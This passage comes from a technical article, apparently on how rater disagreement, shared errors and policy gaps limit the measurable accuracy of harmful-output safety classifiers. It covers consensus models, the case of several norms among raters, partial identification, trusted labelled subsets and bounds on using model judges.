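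|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.86 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 0.77 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 0.57 | 0.656 |

Three quarters of the competition tweets had unanimous labels and only a tenth had 3–2 splits, so easy tweets are probably a large part of why many competition scores were above 0.90. A developer could therefore raise or lower a classifier's score substantially just by changing the share of easy tweets.

The drop on disputed tweets could come from the classifiers or from the labels. Suppose five independent raters are each right with probability p and the two classes are equally common. When the raters split 3–2, two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right with probability p, the same as a single rater. If p is 70% on hard items, a perfect classifier would match only 70% of the 3–2 labels. Those labels still carried some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on disputed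 tweets alone, it scored 0.639 with the real labels and 0.505 with random ones.

*Beyond correlation* (2024) compared an automatic judge with people at each level of human agreement. It found that people agreed with one another much more than with the judge when few items had disputed labels. Disputed items favour the judge because, when two people give different yes-or-no labels, it always matches one of them.

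*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting items on which raters disagree can create a false impression of superhuman judgement. Three people had rated how well summaries described pieces of code. On the summaries where all three ratings differed, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 above the human baseline in both programming languages. The researchers then put a human rater in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two people disagreed. This rater also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for one language and 0.39 for the other, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test.

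A larger panel allows a fairer test, in which some raters select the disputed items and others supply the human baseline. He and colleagues did this with six people who had rated how well descriptions of code changes explained the reason for each change. On disputed items, GPT-4's lead at this task was 0.24 by the usual comparison, but only 0.03 when the raters were split. A safety team with six raters could divide them in the same way.

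Moving from curated items to traffic can change scores even more. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues scored hate-speech models by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The models averaged 87.2% on short test cases written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this fall occurs because hate is rarer in the random tweets, and a random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence of hate.

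In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) extended the data to 540,000 tweets and found that no classifier achieved both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate but with very low precision. The best conventional classifiers still ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, so they had learned to separate much of the hate from other tweets. Many of their false alarms were offensive tweets that did not target a protected group. The raters agreed only moderately on the boundary between hate and other speech, so some of the remaining errors may come from the labels.

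### Estimating each item's difficulty

Some models estimate difficulty for each item instead of relying on groups. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009 and which Shin and Schoenauer Sebag list among the variants of Dawid-Skene, gives rater i an ability α_i and item j an easiness β_j:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ is right on item } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

A rater with an ability of 1 is 98% accurate on items with an easiness of 3.89 and 70% accurate on items with an easiness of 0.85. As easiness approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%.

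Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams, has a similar formula. In its simplest version, the exponent is −(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is the rater's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. A rater whose ability is below the item's difficulty is wrong more often than right, whereas in GLAD a rater with positive ability is never wrong more often than right. Exam designers normally have an answer key, but without one the model must infer the true labels as well as the difficulties.

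Safety datasets often have too few votes per item to separate easy items from hard ones. In the half-and-half example, three raters are unanimous on 94% of the easy items and 37% of the hard ones, so 28% of all unanimous items are hard, and their votes look the same as those on the unanimous easy items. More votes per item would help, as would known features such as the type of prompt.

An output that misleads every rater in the same way is a worse problem, because the model will classify it as easy and its wrong label as correct. Item difficulty also explained little of the majority vote's shortfall in the nine-judge study.

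### New kinds of output

Ceilings also go out of date when the mix of items changes. If the share of hard items in traffic rises from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of the example's raters falls from 96.6% to 92.4%. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy improves from 90% to 95% over the same period, and its errors are independent of the raters'. Its score against one rater's labels would rise only from 87.3% to 88.2%. The developer might think the classifier had stopped improving, although its error rate had halved.

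Monitoring can detect some of these changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms for four safety classifiers. The alarms detected 91.5% of the shifts introduced in the test and went off on 5.6% of the matching streams that had not changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulated a more gradual change by adding new families of harm to a classifier's traffic until attacks made up 30% of it. Its alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any attacks. An alarm indicates that the traffic has changed, but raters still have to label some of the new outputs before anyone can estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

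A policy change can make old labels wrong even for unchanged outputs. In one test, *Regime-Conditional Verification* added a rule that an assistant breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing explicitly harmful. Any such answer that raters had correctly labeled safe under the old policy would need a new label.

Developers also replace test items once models do well on them. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it introduced harder tests, built around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, after scores on the earlier tests had become "relatively saturated". It warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Scores that stay flat from one card to the next could therefore reflect better models tested on harder items.

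## Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Two careful raters can label the same output differently because the policy doesn't cover the case or because they have different ideas of what harm is. The consensus formulas treat every disagreement as a mistake by at least one rater, so when raters disagree for these reasons, a ceiling calculated from their agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

### Slips, gaps in the policy and different norms

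A slip is a label that the rater would change on a second look, for instance after misreading the output or clicking the wrong button. Other disagreements would remain however many times the raters looked again. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime for the technology company Cisco and had four people use them to label conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. One of the four people flagged the request. The hate-speech definition covers the "glorification of hate" but doesn't mention genocide denial, so neither flagging the request nor leaving it unflagged is wrong until the policy's owners add a rule on denial.

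Another user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free. The definition of non-violent crime lists piracy, yet three of the four raters didn't flag the request. Berlin and Swanda suspect these raters didn't think of piracy as a real crime.

Only disagreements caused by slips are noise around one true label. The request about the genocide has no true label under the policy as written. The piracy request has one, but the three people who got it wrong made the same error and would probably repeat it on the next piracy request. Some policies also ask raters for their own judgement, such as whether they find a text offensive. The correct label then depends on the norm each rater applies.

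In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish errors, which would become rarer if raters had more time, context and expertise, from differences of opinion, which would remain. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Even a rater who gives the same comment two different labels may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake.

### A worked example with two norms

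Suppose 60% of raters follow one norm and 40% follow another, the two norms give opposite labels on 20% of items, and all raters apply their norm without error. Two raters drawn at random share a norm with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Raters who share a norm always agree, and those with different norms agree on 80% of items. Average agreement is therefore 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 90.4%, and the consensus formula gives a competence of √(2 × 0.904 − 1) = 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

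That figure is not the accuracy of any rater in the pool. By their own norm, all the raters are 100% accurate. By the majority's norm, 60% of them are 100% accurate and the rest are right on 80% of items. The highest accuracy a classifier can reach depends on which norm it follows and whose labels it has to match.

| Labels used for scoring | Classifier that follows the majority norm | Classifier that follows the minority norm |
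|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of a large panel | 100% | 80% |
| Majority vote of three random raters | 93% | 87% |
| One random rater | 92% | 88% |

An analyst who accepted the 95% figure would expect a large panel's majority label to be almost always right, and would blame the second classifier for the whole 20-point gap. More training data or a larger model wouldn't close that gap unless the classifier also learned the other norm from its labels. With panels of three, the label on a disputed item depends on which raters happen to be working that day, and it follows the minority norm 35% of the time.

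### Finding more than one answer key

The factor analysis that Romney and colleagues used to check for a single answer key can also reveal the two groups. With ten of these raters, six from the majority and four from the minority, the table of corrected agreements (2m − 1) has an entry of 1 for two raters who share a norm and 0.6 for two who don't. The table has two nonzero eigenvalues, 8.1 and 1.9. The eigenvector for the second has positive values for one group and negative values for the other, so its signs show which raters share a norm.

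However, the first eigenvalue is 4.3 times the second, so this pool passes the usual three-to-one test for a single shared culture. It would fail only if the norms differed on at least about 27% of items. In this example, a better warning that the raters don't share one culture is that the second eigenvalue is much larger than the third. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) shows how easily panels can pass the three-to-one test. It had language models play four people from each of 20 countries and choose sides in 310 dilemmas. Every panel passed with both models tested, and the median ratio was above 22. Yet the four personas in a panel disagreed on about 10% of dilemmas on average, and on 33% in the most divided panel.

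Later versions of consensus theory allow several answer keys. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assume that each person answers according to exactly one key, as members of opposing parties might when answering the same questions about policy. They prove that the correlation between two people's answers is then the product of three numbers: each person's correlation with their own key, and the correlation between the two keys. For yes-or-no labels with even guessing, the same reasoning gives

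$$2m_{ij}-1 = D_i\,D_j\,(2k_{ij}-1)$$

where k_ij is the share of items on which the two raters' keys match. When everyone shares a key, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the original one. In the worked example D is 1 for everyone and k is 0.8 between the groups, which gives the 0.6 in the table.

Anders and colleagues choose the number of keys by finding where the eigenvalues drop sharply, then fit the model and check whether data simulated from it show the same pattern. They credit Anders and Batchelder with a 2012 version for yes-or-no answers. The model in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* infers the number of keys from the data. It predicts each key's answer from a numerical representation of the item, so it can extend a group's norm to items that nobody in the group has rated.

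For a safety team, these models have two drawbacks. They work best when the same raters label many of the same items, but most projects divide items among so many raters that any two share few of them. The models also can't distinguish a norm from a shared misconception, because people who think piracy is acceptable and people who have misread the rule on piracy vote the same way. Someone has to compare each answer key with the written policy to find out which one the policy supports.

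### Raters' backgrounds

If norms differ between groups, the labels depend on who the raters are. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested this on 25,500 news comments, two thirds of which they sampled for mentions of African American or LGBTQ people. They recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who identified as neither, and collected five ratings per comment from each pool.

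The average differences were small. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% higher than the control pool's, while the African American pool showed no significant difference. The largest gap was for threats, where the odds were 22% higher for the LGBTQ pool and 40% higher for the African American pool. But the African American pool was slightly less likely than the control pool to label something an insult.

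Small average differences between pools can hide larger differences on individual comments that cancel out. For about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's mean toxicity rating was at least one point above or below the control pool's on a four-point scale. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each mean rests on five ratings. But chance doesn't easily explain why 71% of the comments with these differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' means were equal.

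Larger panels reduce the role of chance, but their majority label can still differ from an expert's. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The majority label of the remaining 104 differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. The expert saw a violation that the majority didn't in 30% of conversations, and the majority saw one that the expert didn't in 4%.

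Independent rating mistakes would almost cancel out in a vote of 104 people, so they can explain little of this gap. The crowd and the experts, who also wrote rating guidelines, must have differed systematically in standards or knowledge. A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would score only 66% against the crowd's majority. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so the gap in ordinary traffic is probably smaller. Aroyo and colleagues also found that agreement varied between ethnic groups, but the group that agreed most depended on the measure. They say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

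Studies of AI-generated images have had similar results. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The gaps shrink by half or more when the question is about other people, so a project can change how much a rater's background matters by changing what it asks. Age made almost no difference to answers to the first question. *Just a strange pic* (2025) tested whether raters were reacting to pictures of their own group by removing the 200 images that depicted race or nationality. The difference between White and non-White raters' harm scores stayed almost the same.

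Raters' politics may also affect their labels, although the evidence is weaker. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected three people's labels for each of 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Ideology was most strongly associated with the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Raters further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech. But only 34 people took part, six of whom called themselves conservative or very conservative, and the tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent observations. One or two unusually strict raters could have produced much of the pattern.

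### Longer definitions

A developer can try to remove these differences by writing more rules. Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. They gave their definitions to four people and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows how often three of the people disagreed among themselves about the user's intent, and how often the three models did.

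| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the consensus formula would give an accuracy of 89% for each person and 97% for each model based on these figures. The figures concern the user's intent, which can be clear even when the system's answer is hard to judge.

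A single rule may explain most of the human disagreement about crime. People split on 118 conversations (301 per 1,000), and Berlin and Swanda count about 100 cases like the piracy request. If the one person who applied the piracy rule was among the three compared, people would have split on only about 18 conversations without that rule. That would make them about as consistent as the models, which split on 33.

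Berlin and Swanda also examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models gave different labels. They found two recurring human errors. People often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also flagging it as non-violent crime, although the task allowed several labels. They also flagged text that sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target or political criticism of public figures, without working through the definition.

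These are errors under the written definition, which the models had followed more closely. The models' unanimity does not necessarily mean that the rules are clear, because models can share errors.

The best evidence that clearer rules reduce disagreement comes from a comparison that changed only the definition. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and in 1.5 with the long one. The models' shared training can't explain the drop, because the same models were used both times. But part of the drop may come from the long definition's many exclusions, since models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree.

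Unanimity can show that a definition settles a case without showing that it settles it as the policy's owners would want. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 26 HarmBench conversations, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four people had called 23 of the 26 harassment, so models that followed this version faithfully would have agreed with one another but contradicted all four people on those 23. Berlin and Swanda revised the definition.

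Models can also agree on answers that people don't share, as Pothugunta and Lalor found with survey questions. In the election study, pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.62 on hate speech, while no model scored above 0.46 against the human majority. But the human labels were unreliable, with an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of people, so the low agreement between models and the human majority isn't entirely due to the models.

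Even with the long definitions, the three models had 191 disagreements on WildChat. Most of those checked in a random sample were ambiguous. The models typically cited different passages of the same document, such as a rule against slurs and an exception for educational use. A human reviewer could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

### A ceiling for items with no single right label

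When the policy leaves an item undecided, a classifier can't be right or wrong about the true label, but it can still predict what raters will say. As explained earlier, its best score against a random rater comes from always giving the most common label. If p_i(y) is the share of all potential raters who would give item i the label y, the ceiling over M items is the average share of the most common label:

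$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_y\,p_i(y)$$

In the example with two norms, this is 80% × 1 + 20% × 0.6 = 92%, the table's highest score against a random rater.

With only a few votes per item, the observed top share is usually too high. If raters are evenly split on an item, three votes are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the observed top share averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, while the true top share is 0.5.

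| Votes on an evenly split item | Average share of the most common label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

A ceiling computed directly from three votes is therefore too high, so a classifier that has reached the true ceiling will seem to have room to improve.

Correcting for this requires an assumption about how evenly the items divide people. Suppose three raters split on 15% of a pool. If 20% of the items divide people evenly and the rest are clear, the accuracy ceiling is 90%. If 31% divide people 80 to 20 and the rest are clear, the ceiling is 94%. Both pools can produce the same vote counts, and the uncorrected calculation gives 95% for either.

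Inoshita, whose range of estimates for emotion labels appeared earlier, built a method around this problem. It starts from entropy, which measures how spread out the labels on an item are. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone agrees and 1 bit when two labels divide people evenly. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, links an item's entropy H to the error rate e of any classifier on it:

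$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

Here K is the number of possible labels and h(e) is the entropy of a split between e and 1 − e. When H is large, e must be large too. With only two labels, such as safe and unsafe, the last term is zero and the lowest possible error is the minority's share, as in the ceiling formula. With more labels the bound can be loose. If there are three labels and raters divide 60 to 40 between two of them, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only about 22%. Inoshita therefore relies mainly on the top share and reports the Fano bound beside it.

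Entropy estimates are also too low when an item has few raters. Three votes on an evenly split item give an average of 0.69 bits, when the true value is 1. Inoshita's correction estimates how common clear and divided items are across the whole dataset, then combines this with the votes on each item, so that three matching votes are no longer treated as proof that everyone would agree. He compares the result with the uncorrected estimate and with another estimator designed for small samples. To avoid circularity, he uses half of each item's raters to estimate the ceiling and the other half to score the classifier.

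Raters' slips also spread the labels. Inoshita uses each rater's labels across many items to estimate how often that rater labels at random, and removes that share from the spread. He then accepts a claim only if it holds under the least favourable combination of these choices.

For emotion labels, the result depended heavily on the estimator, with disagreement accounting for between 38% and slightly more than 100% of a typical classifier's errors. After varying the settings further, Inoshita claims only that disagreement accounts for at least about a third of them.

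The result for offensive language is closer to harmful-output classification. A public classifier had an error rate of 33.2% on tweets collected by Leonardelli and colleagues, each with five labels. By the cautious estimate, 13.7 points of that came from disagreement among raters, and by the highest, about 21 points did. At least 12 points were therefore the classifier's own errors, which is unsurprising because it hadn't trained on these tweets. The ceiling also applies only to these raters, their instructions and the text they saw, so different raters or clearer instructions would change it.

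### Majority labels or the spread of labels

The simplest argument for majority labels is that a filter has to either pass or block each output. A majority vote also cancels out raters' independent mistakes and gives developers a single score to track. If the policy settles an item, the dissenting votes are mistakes, and a classifier that learned to reproduce them would be worse. Berlin and Swanda take this view, but they would resolve disagreements by improving the definition rather than counting votes, because in their piracy example a majority vote would have contradicted the policy.

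Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping the spread of ratings, because rude or offensive comments may have no correct label and the share of raters who object can itself be the label. A majority vote gives a 51–49 split the same label as a unanimous verdict. In the example with two norms, a large panel's majority labels would leave out what 40% of the raters thought. With a classifier that predicts the share, a children's service could block anything that at least a tenth of people would find harmful, while a research tool could block only what a clear majority would.

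*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) uses graded scores for similar reasons. Its filter gives each response one score for safety and another for fit with norms that are widespread in Arab societies. An answer that calls frog meat safe to eat can score well on safety and badly on cultural fit. Each operator sets its own thresholds. On the cultural scale, the filter's average error against human ratings was 0.79 points out of a possible 4, about the same as the average difference of 0.80 between two raters. As with agreement rates, a filter could do better than this. If ratings scatter around an item's average in a bell curve, a filter that always predicted that average would be off by about 0.57 points on average.

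Predicting the spread of ratings costs more because it takes many raters per item to measure each share, and the raters have to resemble the people whose views matter. Accuracy also doesn't capture how close the predicted shares are to the real ones, so developers use scores such as cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two match. On an item that divides people 60 to 40, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, which is the item's entropy.

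The spread of ratings can also mislead when harm depends on facts. If nine of ten raters pass an answer about a toxic compound and the tenth, the only chemist, flags it, a classifier trained to predict the spread will learn to rate the answer 10% harmful, even though the chemist may have been the only rater who could see that it contained a working synthesis.

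## What can be concluded without assuming independence

If raters may share errors in any way, their agreement can only rule out some values for their accuracy. Statisticians call this partial identification. The data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range to a single value.

If two raters agree on a share m of yes-or-no items, their average accuracy can be at most (1 + m)/2, the same limit given earlier for a classifier's average score against them. It can be as low as (1 − m)/2, which happens if both are wrong whenever they agree. For the two SalamahBench experts, the range is 7.1% to 92.9%. The consensus formula's estimate of 92.3% is near the top of that range, so if independence fails, their true average accuracy could be much lower than the estimate but at most about 0.6 percentage points higher.

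### What the votes leave open

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what a panel of language models can reveal about prevalence when the models' errors may depend on one another in any way. If θ is the prevalence, the share of items that receive a particular pattern of votes x is

$$P(x) = \theta\,P(x \mid \text{harmful}) + (1-\theta)\,P(x \mid \text{safe})$$

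Suppose the votes were unrelated to the truth, so that each pattern of votes was equally common among harmful and safe items. The equation would then hold for any prevalence θ from 0 to 1, so the votes alone can't rule out any value. Adding models, repeating prompts or summarising the votes differently doesn't help. Without further assumptions, a valid 95% confidence interval would have to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

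The same argument applies to accuracy. A rater who flags 30% of items regardless of their content is right on 70% of them if all are safe and 30% if all are harmful.

Some plausible assumptions don't narrow the range at all. One is that harmful items receive at least as many flags as safe ones, since the two could receive equally many. A similar assumption was enough to rule out the swapped solution under independence. Without independence, even assuming that harmful items receive strictly more flags would barely narrow the range, because the difference could be tiny.

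Minimum accuracies from an outside source do narrow the range. If a rater flags a share w of all items, catches at least a share a of the harmful ones and passes at least a share b of the safe ones, then

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had also determined the true labels, and 65% of the responses were toxic.

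| What the analyst uses | Range for the share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Votes alone | 0–100% |
| Number of flags per response, with the models' average error rates | 34.8–73.1% |
| Each model's own flags and error rates | 49.7–70.7% |
| The same, allowing for sampling error in the error rates | 46.8–74.4% |

Recording only the number of flags nearly doubles the width of the range, because the analyst can no longer give GPT-4's votes more weight than those of the much weaker Claude-2. The ranges are wide partly because the analyst treats the error rates only as minimums. Treating them as exact would give a single value, but the analyst would have to trust that the rates stay the same on new items.

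### A trusted random subset

The main remedy is to have a more reliable process label a random subset of the items. Specialists might review each item with more time, for example, and without seeing the original labels. The share of reference labels that match theirs then estimates label accuracy r directly, whatever the dependence between raters. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of items needed is

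$$n = r(1-r)\left(\frac{1.96}{e}\right)^2$$

If r is near 97%, estimating it with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 1,100 items, and a margin of half a point takes about 4,500. After estimating r, the developer can use the earlier range for a classifier's accuracy. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the corresponding range for missed cases and false alarms together.

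Measuring missed harm takes far more items when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and the reference labels mark about 90% of those as harmful. A random sample of 1,100 outputs would contain about 11 harmful ones, and the labels would miss about one. Estimating the miss rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 harmful outputs, which means sampling about 14,000 outputs at random.

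Stratified sampling reduces the number of outputs that reviewers have to check. Suppose that at least one rater or classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 outputs, and that these include 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A random 700 of the 5,000 would supply the 140 harmful outputs. But reviewers also have to sample the other 95,000, which contain any harmful outputs that every rater and classifier missed. If they check 1,000 of these and find no harm, as many as 285 of the 95,000 could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. Including those 285 would raise an estimated miss rate from 9% to 29%.

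### Measuring shared errors with the subset

Trusted labels also show how often raters are wrong together. In the toxicity data, the three models missed 20.5%, 33.8% and 65.5% of the 650 toxic responses. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed about 30 of those responses, but all three missed 92. All three also wrongly flagged 15 of the 350 non-toxic responses, compared with about one expected if their errors were independent.

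These shared errors badly distort an estimate based on agreement. The first column below comes from fitting the two-rate model to the published vote patterns, without using the experts' labels.

| | Estimated from the votes | Against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses | 51% | 65% |
| Toxic responses that GPT-4 catches | 97% | 80% |
| Toxic responses that GPT-4 Turbo catches | 87% | 66% |
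| Toxic responses that Claude-2 catches | 43% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 94% | 76% |

A developer who relied on agreement would expect a perfect classifier to score 94% against the majority label, but it would score 76% if the experts are right. The models are old and the panel is small, but the developer could not detect the problem from the votes, because three raters provide only enough data to fit the two-rate model, with none left to test it.

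### What four or more raters allow

With a fourth rater, an analyst can compare predicted and actual vote counts, and can also add correlation terms and check whether the model fits significantly better, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes. Dependence is easier to detect in large samples. In simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, overall checks detected the dependence in 42–59% of data sets with 500 items and in 80–87% of those with 5,000.

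Their results also explain why checks on individual pairs so often flag the wrong pair. In one setting, four tests were each 90% accurate, and tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients. Those two agreed 87% of the time, and every other pair agreed 82% of the time. To fit the 87%, the independence model overestimated the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. It then underestimated the accuracy of tests 3 and 4 to compensate, and so predicted that they would agree only 79% of the time. The misfit therefore appeared between tests 3 and 4, even though they were independent.

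Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, offer a way to group raters whose errors go together. Let r_ij be the covariance between two raters' votes, which measures how far they move together beyond what their flagging rates would produce. Under independence it is a product of one number per rater, so any four raters satisfy

$$r_{ij}\,r_{kl} = r_{il}\,r_{kj}$$

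Suppose four raters are each 90% accurate, half the items are harmful, and raters 1 and 2 share errors. With votes coded as 1 and −1, raters 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.80, and every other pair has 0.64. Multiplying the covariances of pairs 1–2 and 3–4 gives 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, but pairs 1–4 and 2–3 give 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. The difference shows that some raters are dependent, but it would be the same if raters 3 and 4 shared errors instead. Adding a fifth, independent rater makes it possible to tell which pair does. Jaffe and colleagues score each pair by adding up these differences over all choices of two other raters, and with five raters the score for pair 1–2 is three times that of any other pair.

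An analyst can also build dependence into the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each judge a tendency h to flag and each pair of judges a coupling w:

$$P(x \mid t) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(t)}x_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}^{(t)}x_jx_k\Big)$$

Here x_j is 1 if judge j flags the item, and t is the true label. A positive coupling means two judges tend to flag the same items, so their agreement counts for less. With six judge models, this approach labelled items more accurately than Dawid-Skene and weighted voting on three tasks, including toxicity.

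Such models need many raters. With four, the two-rate model has only six more observations than unknowns, and separate couplings between each pair of raters for harmful and safe items would add 12 unknowns. The form of the dependence is also hard to identify. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that models with different kinds of dependence can give different accuracy estimates yet be almost impossible to tell apart by fit with ten or fewer tests.

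Trusted labels (here, diagnoses) mattered more than the choice of model in the simulations. With 250 people, a prevalence of 8% and no trusted diagnoses, estimates of the share of cases a test caught were off by as much as 40 percentage points on average. Trusted diagnoses for a fifth of the people cut that maximum to about 10 points, even when the fitted model was wrong.

### Errors that everyone shares

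None of these tests can detect an error that all the raters share. If every rater follows the same faulty source, and departs from it independently of the others, the covariance between any two raters is still a product of one number for each. This is the same pattern they would show if they were independent given the true label, so the method of Jaffe and colleagues detects no dependence.

A trusted subset reveals an error the raters share only if its specialist reviewers don't make it too. If the guideline doesn't mention fiction, reviewers who follow it may wrongly pass the same stories as the raters, and a larger subset would only make the wrong accuracy figure more precise. Suppose the reviewers are right on 99% of items and the reference labels match theirs on 97%. The labels' true accuracy could then be anywhere from 96% to 98%. But the 99% is an assumption unless someone checks the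 reviewers against the policy owners' rulings or against facts, such as whether the code in an answer works as an attack.

### Sampling error in the ceiling

A different sample of items or raters would have given a different ceiling. A developer can estimate how different by drawing items at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then recomputing the ceiling, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Responses to the same prompt should stay together in each draw, since they aren't independent.

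If the raters come from a larger pool, each draw should resample them as well. This works badly with three or four raters, because a rater drawn twice agrees perfectly with itself. With so few, leaving out one rater at a time is a better check. In the toxicity data, leaving out GPT-4 widened the range for prevalence from 49.7–70.7% to 39.1–73.0%.

The developer should then calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the ceiling and the classifier's score. Suppose 97% of 1,100 trusted items have correct reference labels, and a classifier scores 95% on 2,000 other items. The gap is two points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4. With only 300 trusted items, the interval would run from −0.2 to 4.2, so the classifier might already be at the ceiling. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid whatever the true accuracy but gives much wider margins. On 1,000 items, its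 one-sided 95% margin is 3.9 points, compared with 0.9 from the usual formula at 97% accuracy.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for false assumptions. When Okkaoglu and colleagues wrongly assumed independence, their 95% intervals for the share of cases that each dependent test caught contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 items per data set, that figure fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

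### How far model judges can replace trusted labels

Developers would like cheap model judges to do most of the trusted labelling, but a judge's raw labels can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of items, and every classifier is right on those items and some others. A classifier with 95% accuracy shares half of the judge's errors, so it matches the judge on 95% of items. A perfect classifier matches the judge on only 90%, so it gets a lower score despite being more accurate.

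A small trusted sample can correct this bias. Let s be 1 when the label under test is right and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be 1 when that label matches the judge's and 0 otherwise. The developer averages s̃ over many items and adds the average of s − s̃ over the trusted sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this general kind can make each trusted label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. If the judge is no more accurate than the classifier or labels under test, ρ² is at most one half, so even an unlimited supply of the judge's labels reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

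The table applies this bound to reference labels that are 97% accurate, with a margin of one point and a judge whose errors are independent of the labels' errors.

| Judge's accuracy | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | about 1,120 |
| 90% | about 930 |
| 97% | about 590 |
| 99% | about 290 |

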